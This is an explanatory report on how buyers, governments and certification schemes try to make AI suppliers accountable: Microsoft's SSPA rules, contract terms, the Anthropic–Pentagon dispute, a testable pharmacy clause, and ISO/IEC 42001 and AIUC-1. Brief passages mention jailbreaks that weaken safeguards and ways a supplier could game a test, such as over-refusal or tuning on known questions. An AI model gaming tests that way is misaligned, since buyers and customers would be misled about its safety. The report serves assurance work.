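Some large buyers already write AI requirements into their purchasing rules. Microsoft's are unusually easy to study because the company publishes them in full and revises them roughly once a year. In October 2024 it required AI suppliers to red-team their systems and fix the weaknesses before deployment. By March 2026 it had dropped that requirement but extended its outside checks to more suppliers.

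### How Microsoft checks its suppliers

Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme (SSPA) applies worldwide to suppliers that handle its confidential or personal data, or that use AI systems in their work for the company. New suppliers can't start work until they comply, according to the programme's public page, *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance Program*.

If the fifteen-person software company won a contract to put its medicines assistant on a website for Microsoft's staff, it would first fill in a profile. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) lists the profile's questions, including what data the supplier handles, whether it uses subcontractors and whether it provides AI systems. The answers determine which requirements the supplier must meet. A supplier could avoid the AI requirements by leaving AI out of its profile, but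 then Microsoft's staff could not order AI work from it.

The company would have 90 days to state whether it complies with each of Microsoft's Data Protection Requirements. An authorised representative would sign the answers, and the company would repeat this self-attestation every year. It could mark a requirement as not applicable, but it would have to explain why, and Microsoft's reviewers would check the explanation.

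Suppliers of AI systems also need outside confirmation, which they can get by hiring an assessor to check their answers to Section K, the AI part of the requirements, or by submitting a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, who may belong to an accountancy body, be a certified ISO auditor or hold a recognised privacy or security qualification.

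A supplier that has done all this gets green status. If it misses the deadline, its status turns red and Microsoft's purchasing software blocks new orders covered by the programme. Microsoft may also remove the supplier from its payment system. Because the software blocks the orders, no manager at Microsoft has to decide to punish a supplier, whereas the car makers' suppliers could doubt that anyone would act on a missed ISO 14001 deadline.

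The assessment itself is less demanding. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) tells assessors to validate the supplier's answers, not to decide which requirements apply. The final letter cannot include unmet requirements, so the supplier has to correct any failures first, which should get some faults fixed. But the assessor works for the supplier, as with SOC 2 reports, and assessors compete for clients. One of them, SC&H, advertises compliance in 60 days or less. Microsoft can ask for the assessor's test records, which gives the assessor some reason to be careful.

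### What version 12 dropped and kept

Version 10 of the requirements, issued in October 2024, had an unusually direct rule on testing (Microsoft, 2024). Suppliers had to red-team their AI systems and address any vulnerabilities before deployment. They also needed documents showing that they had a red-teaming process and had addressed the vulnerabilities.

The rule had no minimum number of test attacks, no list of topics and no definition of a serious failure. The software company could have spent one afternoon trying to trick its assistant, written a two-page report and claimed to comply. Still, an assessor could have asked for the report, and a company that had never attacked its own product would not have had one.

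Version 11, which took effect in April 2025, still required red teaming, but version 12 dropped it. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a guide from a firm that carries out these assessments, lists it among the removed requirements. Microsoft's own documents confirm the removal. The AI section of the Chinese edition of version 12 (Microsoft, 2026) has no red-teaming requirement, and there is none among the 63 requirement titles in the English assessment template.

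Microsoft's programme guide gives no reason for the change. Sefchick (2026), in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, an article from SC&H, interprets it as a move from a single test towards responsibility for the system throughout its life. That is an assessor's interpretation, and Microsoft may have had other reasons.

| Subject | Version 10, October 2024 | Version 12, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming before deployment | Required | No such requirement |
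| Groups who may get worse service | Supplier must identify and disclose them | No such requirement |
| Responsible AI programme | A separate requirement | No separate requirement, but its documents still serve as evidence |
| Prohibited AI practices | No separate requirement | Supplier must not use them in work for Microsoft |
| Incident plan | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment | Required | Required |
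| Acceptable error ranges | Supplier defines and discloses them | Supplier defines and discloses them |
| Notice of changes in the system | Required | Required |
| Action if the system proves unfit for its use | Required | Required |

Much of what Microsoft kept would be useful to any buyer. The supplier's incident plan must cover how to return the system to an earlier version, how to switch off individual features, and how long each would take. The supplier must tell Microsoft when the system's functions change or when it learns something new about the system's accuracy or safety. If the system proves unsuitable for an intended use, the supplier must either withdraw that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or stop using the system.

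Testing also carries over in a weaker form. Evidence for the annual risk assessment includes testing and monitoring as the system changes, and suppliers must document their protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A careful supplier would probably run attacks to check that protection, but others could only describe their filter, even if fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals.

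The rule on error ranges has another gap, because the supplier chooses the range. The software company could declare that up to 2% of its answers about doses may be wrong, and then comply by staying within that limit. Microsoft would at least know the figure and could refuse to buy.

Version 12 covers more firms than version 11, which required an outside assessment only for "publishers", the firms that own, manage or control an AI system. Under version 11, a supplier that only used Microsoft Copilot or another company's AI could answer no to the AI question, according to Microsoft's *FY25 Program Guide*. Version 12 adds "deployers", which integrate, host or run an AI system for Microsoft's staff, its customers or the public, even if someone else developed it. A contractor that sets up another firm's chatbot on a Microsoft help page, for example, now needs an assessment or a certificate. A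 translation agency whose staff polish their drafts with a chatbot would probably still fall outside the definition.

That extends Microsoft's requirements to deployers, which labs struggle to supervise. But Microsoft also removed a stricter tier for the riskiest systems. Version 11 required suppliers of systems for "sensitive uses", such as medical treatment, mental health and credit scoring, to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In version 12 the certificate is one of two options for every AI supplier, regardless of the system's risk. Schellman says suppliers no longer have to choose from Microsoft's preferred assessors for the AI section. Individual Microsoft departments can still set extra requirements in their own contracts.

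Since version 11, Microsoft has also required a supplier's subcontractors to accept terms "no less protective of Microsoft" than the supplier's own, according to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v11* (2025). This flow-down clause may be hard to apply to AI. A subcontractor is a firm to which the supplier delegates its obligations under the contract, and it is debatable whether that includes a lab that provides a model through an API. If it does, the fifteen-person company would have to persuade a frontier lab to accept Microsoft's terms. More likely, the company would compare those terms with the lab's standard ones and hope they were close enough.

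There seem to be no public figures on how many AI suppliers have turned red, or on whether their products became safer. The programme shows that a large buyer can get thousands of details about AI written down and checked, but not whether those details affect what an assistant tells a customer. Microsoft is better placed than anyone to study that, and could compare suppliers' incidents before and after their first assessment.

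### What other buyers ask for, and what they sign

Insurers, banks and hospitals buy a lot of AI, and most of the published terms for these purchases come from their regulators and industry groups. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together American state regulators, published a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Under the bulletin, insurers should check their outside AI suppliers and, where such terms are appropriate and available, get audit rights and the supplier's promise to cooperate with regulators. The qualification is realistic, since a small insurer may find no supplier that offers those terms.

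American banking regulators issued similar guidance in 2023 covering all of a bank's suppliers, including performance measures, audits, subcontractors and how to end a contract. For hospitals, the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, offers a standard form on which a supplier describes its model, the model's intended use and its test results. The form makes products easier to compare, but it doesn't replace a hospital's own tests.

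Signed AI contracts are usually confidential, so researchers mostly study the standard terms that companies publish. In *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2024), Edwards and colleagues found that providers of generative AI tended to shift responsibility for outputs to users. A 2025 analysis published by Stanford's CodeX centre, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout, reported that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% gave a warranty of regulatory compliance. These figures describe the terms vendors first offer. Large customers can negotiate better ones, but a small business, such as a pharmacy with nine shops, will often have to accept what is offered.

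Four kinds of contract term matter most to a deployer, and the usual versions of all four fit AI badly. A software company typically warrants that its product will work as documented. If the documentation doesn't mention how often an AI assistant gives the wrong drug dose, a wrong dose may not breach the warranty. An audit right usually lets the customer inspect records, which helps little if the supplier never tested the product. It may not let the customer test the product directly, for example by sending it several hundred difficult questions.

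Contracts often let the supplier improve its service at any time. Customers want this for a booking system, but if a supplier switches to a new AI model and tells the customer a month later, the customer has spent that month relying on tests of the old model.

Liability caps limit what a supplier pays when something goes wrong, often to the fees from the previous year. With an invented fee of $300 a month, the cap for the pharmacy chain would be:

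12 × $300 = $3,600

An injury from a wrong dose could easily cost a hundred times the software company's liability cap, and the pharmacy or its insurer would have to cover the difference. The cap therefore weakens the software company's reason to prevent such errors. But without a cap, a single claim could bankrupt a company of fifteen people, and it might stop selling to pharmacies. A higher cap for injuries, backed by the software company's insurance, would be a reasonable compromise, and it would also give that insurer a reason to ask about testing.

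### Governments as buyers

Governments can set terms for many suppliers at once and publish them for others to copy. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set general rules for buying AI in memo M-25-22 of April 2025, which replaced a memo from the previous administration. The rules apply to tenders from October 2025. They tell agencies to prevent suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid depending on one supplier. Agencies should also make sure they can monitor a system's performance and risks, and should get notice before a supplier adds new AI features.

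A companion memo, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as a system that largely determines who receives a benefit, it requires testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Neither memo sets a pass mark, so each agency must decide how many errors it will accept. The purchasing memo also excludes national security systems and ordinary commercial products that happen to contain some AI.

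A third memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. Its purpose is to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, which has little to do with preventing injuries, but what it requires of buyers is still useful. Agencies that buy a language model must obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy, a card describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. A reseller that had never read the lab's system card would therefore have to obtain it.

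In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs the government's main purchasing catalogue, proposed a standard AI clause. The draft would let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose, ban training on government data, and make a contractor responsible for the companies whose AI it uses. It would also bar the system from refusing requests because of a supplier's own discretionary policies. A small reseller would find it hard to guarantee this behavior, because the lab trains the model to refuse and the reseller can't retrain it.

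The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of public buyers updated in March 2025, are voluntary and grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam had written. A full version covers high-risk systems and a lighter one covers the rest. The full version requires a supplier to manage risks, keep logs and technical documentation, make human oversight possible and let the buyer audit its compliance. The clauses are attached to a contract, so they leave matters such as payment and liability to the main agreement. The buyer and supplier also have to set the required level of accuracy themselves, which is the hardest part for a town that has never bought AI before.

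American local governments have a simpler tool. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies led by the city of San José, publishes a fact sheet for AI suppliers to complete. Suppliers use it to describe their system, including its purpose, training data, performance and known limits. A town with one purchasing officer can attach the form to a tender instead of writing its own. But suppliers are describing their own products, and the town may have nobody who can tell whether an accuracy figure is good.

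These rules work best when a purchase goes through a formal tender, and many AI purchases don't. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. They found that cities often acquire AI in other ways. A department may buy a cheap tool on a purchasing card, accept a free trial or use a contract that another public body has already negotiated. A company can also add AI features to software the city already owns.

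The interviews can't show how much of the cities' AI comes in this way. But the routes make sense, because procurement rules exist mainly to control spending, and a free trial requires none. A police department could therefore start using a free report-writing tool without anyone sending its maker a fact sheet.

Microsoft's method closes part of this gap by attaching the check to the purchase order, whichever purchasing route was used. A city could similarly refuse to pay any invoice for AI from a supplier that hasn't completed a fact sheet. For free trials and new features in software it already uses, the city would need a different control, such as having its IT department approve AI tools before staff can log in.

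### When the buyer wants fewer limits

A buyer can also use its power against a lab's safeguards. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usage rules for national security customers but still banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

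In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to allow "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and it refused two days later, according to the later court opinion as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

In response, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

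The Pentagon argues that the military, which answers to elected leaders, should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a private company should have no veto. It also questions Anthropic's reliability as a supplier. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights, and described an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He concluded that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from an advocacy group that supports the Pentagon's position, stresses the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential tool.

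Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote switch for turning Claude off. It accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and find a supplier with fewer limits, as the court noted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. But it objected to the blacklisting that followed, arguing that openly refusing a contract term is nothing like sabotage. It also argued that the government had punished it for its public statements and had not first given it a proper chance to respond.

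The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the supply chain risk designation that the Pentagon had given Anthropic under the narrower law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Within a week a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that had seemed to contradict it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

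On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, so it made no difference that Anthropic might have noble intentions. The lack of an off switch didn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

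Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering only deliberate, deceptive interference, because it mentions manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Until it does, the designation the appeals court upheld remains in force.

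Better drafting could have settled part of this dispute. A contract could list every forbidden use and bar the lab from adding new ones during its term. Commanders would then know in advance what the system would refuse, which would address much of the worry about reliability. The contract would not settle who should decide whether a lawful use is acceptable, and neither side gave way on that.

The dispute concerned permitted uses, and a contract that allows every lawful use can still require thorough tests. But the dispute also affects other firms in the chain. A contractor that had built a planning tool on Claude for the Pentagon had to find another model, however well the tool had performed, and would have to test the tool again on the replacement. If the ruling stands, labs that want military business also have a reason to drop limits on use before anyone asks. People who think elected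 governments should set those limits will see this as a good result, but it also means that the labs' usage policies, which others rely on as a safeguard, may not hold when the customer is powerful enough.

### A clause that someone could test

Most of the terms above require a supplier to describe its product or procedures. A buyer could also require the assistant to pass a test. The example clause below is for a national pharmacy group buying the medicines assistant. Its numbers are illustrative, and pharmacists would have to set the real ones.

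| Part of the clause | What it would require |
|---|---|
| System tested | The assistant as customers will use it. An annex names the model version, the host, the instructions, the leaflet database and the filters. |
| Test set | 600 realistic questions written by pharmacists whom the buyer appoints. The supplier sees a separate set of examples, but none of the 600. |
| Threshold | At most one dangerous answer, meaning one that could seriously harm a customer who followed it. Two pharmacists judge each answer and a third settles disagreements. The assistant may wrongly refuse at most 30 questions. |
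| Retest | The full test again before any planned change to an item in the annex, and within seven days after an emergency change. Each month, 50 new questions check for changes that nobody announced. |
| Evidence | Every question, answer and verdict, with the date and the version of each part. The buyer keeps a full copy. |
| Remedy | After a failed test, the supplier switches off the affected topics within one day. It has 30 days to fix the fault and pass, and the buyer pays nothing in the meantime. If it fails again, the buyer can leave without a penalty. |

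Microsoft already has several of these provisions in version 12, including published error ranges, notice of changes and a duty to withdraw an unsuitable use. The main additions are that the buyer sets the threshold, holds the test questions and has the right to a new test.

Without the limit on refusals, the supplier could pass by making the assistant refuse everything difficult. Keeping the questions secret prevents the supplier from fine-tuning the assistant on the right answers. The buyer would have to replace any question it shows the supplier after a failure.

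The threshold is a compromise, because a stricter test is more likely to fail a good assistant through bad luck and a more lenient one is more likely to pass a bad assistant. If each answer independently has probability *p* of being dangerous, the chance of no dangerous answers among 600 is (1 − *p*)^600, and the chance of exactly one is 600 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^599. Their sum is the chance of passing when the clause allows one failure.

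| True share of dangerous answers | Chance of passing if no failure is allowed | Chance of passing if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

If no failures are allowed, an assistant that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand questions would fail the 600-question test almost half the time. The supplier would reasonably complain, and might ask to repeat the test until the assistant passed. If one failure is allowed, that assistant would usually pass, but an assistant that gives dangerous answers five times as often would also pass one time in five. More questions would separate the two better but take longer to grade. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to judge an answer, 600 answers take 20 hours, and the clause asks for two pharmacists.

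The monthly check is much weaker. If an unannounced change made 5% of answers dangerous, 50 questions would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. If it made only 0.5% dangerous, the chance would be about 22%. The software company should therefore also promise to use a model version with a fixed date, where the lab offers one, and to pass on any notice from the host about changes to its filters.

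The 600 questions test for ordinary mistakes. To replace the red teaming that Microsoft dropped, the clause would also have to require conversations in which a tester tries to talk the assistant out of its safeguards. The software company should get the lab's written permission for such attacks before it signs, since OpenAI's usage policy doesn't make clear whether they are allowed.

Responsibility for enforcing the clause falls first on the buyer. A national pharmacy group has pharmacists who can judge the assistant's answers, a legal department, and enough business to make the software company listen. But its managers might prefer to overlook a failure once customers rely on the assistant. An automatic stop like Microsoft's would help. If the purchasing system blocked payment for any assistant without a valid test result, a manager would have to sign for an exception.

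The chain of nine shops could write the same clause but would struggle to use it. It would do better to ask for the national group's latest results and a promise that it will get the same version of the assistant. A trade association or the pharmacists' professional body could also run one test a year and let all its members cite the result in their contracts.

A supplier that invents test results to get paid by the US federal government could also face a False Claims Act case, as MORSE did. A private pharmacy has no equivalent means of enforcement, so its copy of the questions and answers matters more.

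The customer with high blood pressure usually can't enforce any of this, because she isn't a party to the contract and probably doesn't know it exists. The pharmacy could publish the date and result of the assistant's last test next to the chat window. She could then see whether anyone had tested it recently, and a two-year-old date would embarrass the pharmacy.

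## What a certificate shows, from ISO 14001 to ISO/IEC 42001

A pharmacy that can't write or grade its own tests may ask the software company for a certificate instead. Microsoft already accepts a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, in place of an assessor's check. Nobody seems to have studied yet whether firms with that certificate run safer AI systems than firms without it. Researchers have had longer to study older standards such as ISO 14001, and an experiment in India tested what happens when the firm under audit no longer picks and pays its auditor.

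### Who checks the certifier

To get the certificate, the software company would hire a certifier, such as the German firm DQS. An accreditation body vouches for the certifier. The American body ANAB has accredited DQS for the competence, impartiality and consistency of its ISO/IEC 42001 audits. ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a group of 99 accreditation bodies that aims to let buyers in one country rely on certificates from another. Buyers can look up accredited certificates in the IAF's CertSearch database, which held more than 2.5 million certifications according to IAF (2025).

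The software company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays fees to the accreditation body. The pharmacy relies on the result but has no say in choosing the auditor. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a competitor, and there are already many. ANAB opened its ISO/IEC 42001 programme in January 2024, and the American standards institute ANSI later counted 15 certifiers that had applied for accreditation or already held it. Accreditation is supposed to keep certifiers strict, but the accreditation body sees only a sample of their audits.

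### Do certified firms behave differently?

Certified factories may perform better than uncertified ones only because well-run factories find it easier to get certified. A useful study therefore has to estimate how the certified factories would have performed without the certificate.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tried to measure how certification affected compliance at 3,709 American plants subject to air pollution law, of which 151 had an ISO 14001 certificate by the end of 2001. They first modelled which plants chose to certify, using size, emissions, inspections and past violations. Then, correcting for that choice, they estimated the share of time each plant spent in breach of the rules in 2000 and 2001. Certification reduced this share by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

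The reported average shares are much closer together, at 11.4% for certified plants and 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated gain therefore depends on the statistical model. One of its assumptions is that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more likely to certify. The justification is that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures instead of amounts. The effect had the same direction in several other models, so the evidence that certification helped is stronger than the evidence for a gain of 25 days.

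The estimated gain was somewhat smaller among plants with perfect past records, which had less to improve. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the management system helps plants that break rules through ignorance, and that the outside audit deters those that break them knowingly. They had no direct evidence for either explanation, but they note that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which also prescribed a management system, did not appear to reduce its members' emissions.

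*Covenants with weak swords*, a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that among more than 3,000 plants, certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. But Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list seven studies that found no relationship or no significant effect. They suggest that some heavily polluting plants get certified to reduce public pressure and inspections. If so, a plant could be certified without improving at all. The published version of their own study of American transport equipment makers, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (2019), concludes that encouraging large firms to certify might still be an effective policy.

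The quality standard ISO 9001 has a better record in one large study. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching adopters with non-adopters whose characteristics suggested they had been about as likely to adopt the standard. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, jobs, total payroll and average earnings.

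This method can't match companies on things the data don't record, such as a manager's ambition. Faster growth also doesn't prove that the certified companies did better work, because a certificate can bring in customers who refuse to buy without one, even if the company's practices stay the same.

Some firms adopt a standard only on paper, which researchers call symbolic adoption. Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations with ISO 14001 certificates and found a gap between what managers said about the system and what people did. Each organisation had adapted the standard to its own aims and constraints. Certified factories also differ in how well they implement ISO 14001, and this affects their environmental performance. The average effect of a certificate may therefore be a poor guide to any one factory.

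Given this evidence, a pharmacy can treat a supplier's certificate as a mildly good sign. But the certificate does little to help it distinguish a supplier that reads its customers' conversations every week from one that hasn't looked at its procedures since preparing for the audit.

### Auditors who don't depend on the plant

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily have had to hire a private environmental auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and water, and sends a report to the state regulator. As formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their approval every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

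The plants, the auditors and the regulator nevertheless all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

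Together with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants that were due for such audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, continued under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
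- They sent staff from engineering colleges on unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old rules. Comparing these with the auditors' readings shows how much the auditors under-reported. The table is calculated from the study's regression results for all pollutants.

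| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned at random, paid centrally and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The old system was least accurate for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the repeat visits found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

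Better auditors don't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations at the plants where they had been assigned.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system, mainly because of lower water pollution. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate by almost half, to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

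The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. It was also known to impose penalties, having cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Accurate audits might have changed much less if nobody had punished the plants that failed them.

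Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, higher pay alone would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

The 29-point gap can't be used to estimate how often ISO certifiers get things wrong, because they work under a different system of supervision and many have international reputations to protect. Their findings are also harder to check, because a second auditor can't measure the thoroughness of a management review the way one can remeasure a chimney's emissions ten days later.

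A large buyer could fairly easily copy most of the experiment for AI. Microsoft, for example, could charge each supplier a flat fee, assign an assessor at random from an approved list, and have a different firm repeat a fifth of the work, rather than letting suppliers choose and pay their own assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for auditing the leading labs, recommends similar changes, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

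### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system. It follows the same pattern as ISO 9001, the quality management standard, so a firm that already has a quality system can reuse much of that system's structure.

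The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The software company would first define which parts of its business and which AI systems the management system covers (clause 4). Its managers would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). The company would then assess its risks and plan how to reduce them (clause 6), provide trained staff and keep documents (clause 7), and carry out the plan (clause 8). It would measure the results and audit itself (clause 9), and correct what went wrong (clause 10).

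It would also have to assess how its assistant could affect individuals, groups and society. A separate guide, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to do this. For a medicines assistant, the assessment should at least identify wrong doses as a danger and specify which customers are most at risk from them.

An annex to the standard lists controls, which are specific measures a firm can take. *LAAF* (2026) groups them under policy, roles, impact assessment, system life cycle, data, transparency and third-party relationships. A firm may leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

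The controls on third parties matter most for a chain of AI firms. They require the software company to divide responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and its customers, to have a process for checking that what it buys fits its approach to AI, and to take its customers' needs into account. To divide the responsibilities properly, it would have to write down whether the lab, the company or the pharmacy reviews the assistant's answers. That would improve on many contracts, because the labs' usage policies bind only the account holder. But the software company can't make a frontier lab answer its questions, so its check of the lab may consist only of reading the system card and keeping a copy.

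The standard has no list of attacks that an assistant must resist and no limit on wrong answers. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI in physical systems such as driverless cars, notes that the standard doesn't certify the safety or security of a deployed system. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the standard for certifiers includes the same caveat. The software company could identify wrong doses as its main risk, appoint someone to deal with them, discuss them at every annual review and keep its certificate while the assistant still gives some. But it could not easily keep the certificate without ever having considered the problem.

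*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) suggests that a firm make red teaming part of its operations under the standard, review the results in internal audits and record how it fixed each failure. An outside auditor could then check that the red teaming took place, though the firm would still decide how hard the tests were. Red teaming would also be more likely to continue after the employee who started it left.

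### Who has the certificate

There seems to be no official public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The standard isn't among the 16 in ISO's survey for 2024, as summarised by Global STD (2025). Two unofficial websites each put the total at about 100 organisations but differ on when it reached that number. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* reports more than 100 within 18 months of the standard's publication, which would be mid-2025, while Explore Agentic's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* reports that the total reached 100 in early 2026. That is a tiny fraction of the millions of businesses that use AI, although certification is still new.

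Firms at the top of the AI supply chain were the first to get the certificate. AI CERTs lists Anthropic and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the holders. Anthropic got its certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. The consultancy KPMG (2025) announced one for its international organisation that December. Smaller holders include the software firms Swimlane and Meltwater. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that Genesys, a seller of customer-service software, is also certified. Most of these holders are established suppliers to large businesses and can spread the cost over many contracts. None of the lists includes a firm as small as the fifteen-person software company.

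A buyer also has to check what the certificate covers. IBM's covers only its Granite models, and Microsoft added Microsoft 365 Copilot to its certificate after the initial certification. If the software company buys a model from a certified cloud provider, the provider's certificate doesn't cover the company's assistant.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI to the general standard for certification bodies, so that audits are competent, consistent and reliable (IEC, 2025). For example, a certifier that has mainly audited factories should not send the same staff to judge an AI risk assessment without further training.

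Under ISO/IEC 42006, the client still pays the certifier. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the standard covers auditors' impartiality but not the strength of their evidence, which can depend on whether anyone could have tampered with a system's logs. Auditors also have few established methods for testing whole AI systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research, found that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and that about two thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals.

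### Certificates that include a test

Some schemes examine the AI system itself. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has a catalogue of questions that assessors use to review a system's technical properties step by step. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) applies the catalogue to software that recognises emotions in faces, and notes that a firm can also use it to assess its own product.

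The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, created AIUC-1, a commercial scheme for AI agents. The company's founders came from Anthropic, McKinsey and two AI safety organisations, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales page, lists the scheme's 51 requirements, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

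| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the audit covers | How an organisation governs its AI | The organisation's controls and a particular AI agent |
| Test attacks | None prescribed | Thousands before certification |
| Frequency | Audit every year, new certificate after three years | Controls every year, technical tests at least every quarter |
| Who does the work | A certifier | An auditor reviews the controls and AIUC runs the technical tests |
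| Who approves the auditor | An accreditation body | AIUC |
| Who chooses the auditor | The firm under audit | The firm under audit |

The auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits. The certifier BSI also offers the review of controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. A firm that already governs its AI well may be able to finish in five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Most of these descriptions come from companies that sell the audits, so they are a better guide to how the scheme should work than to how strict it is.

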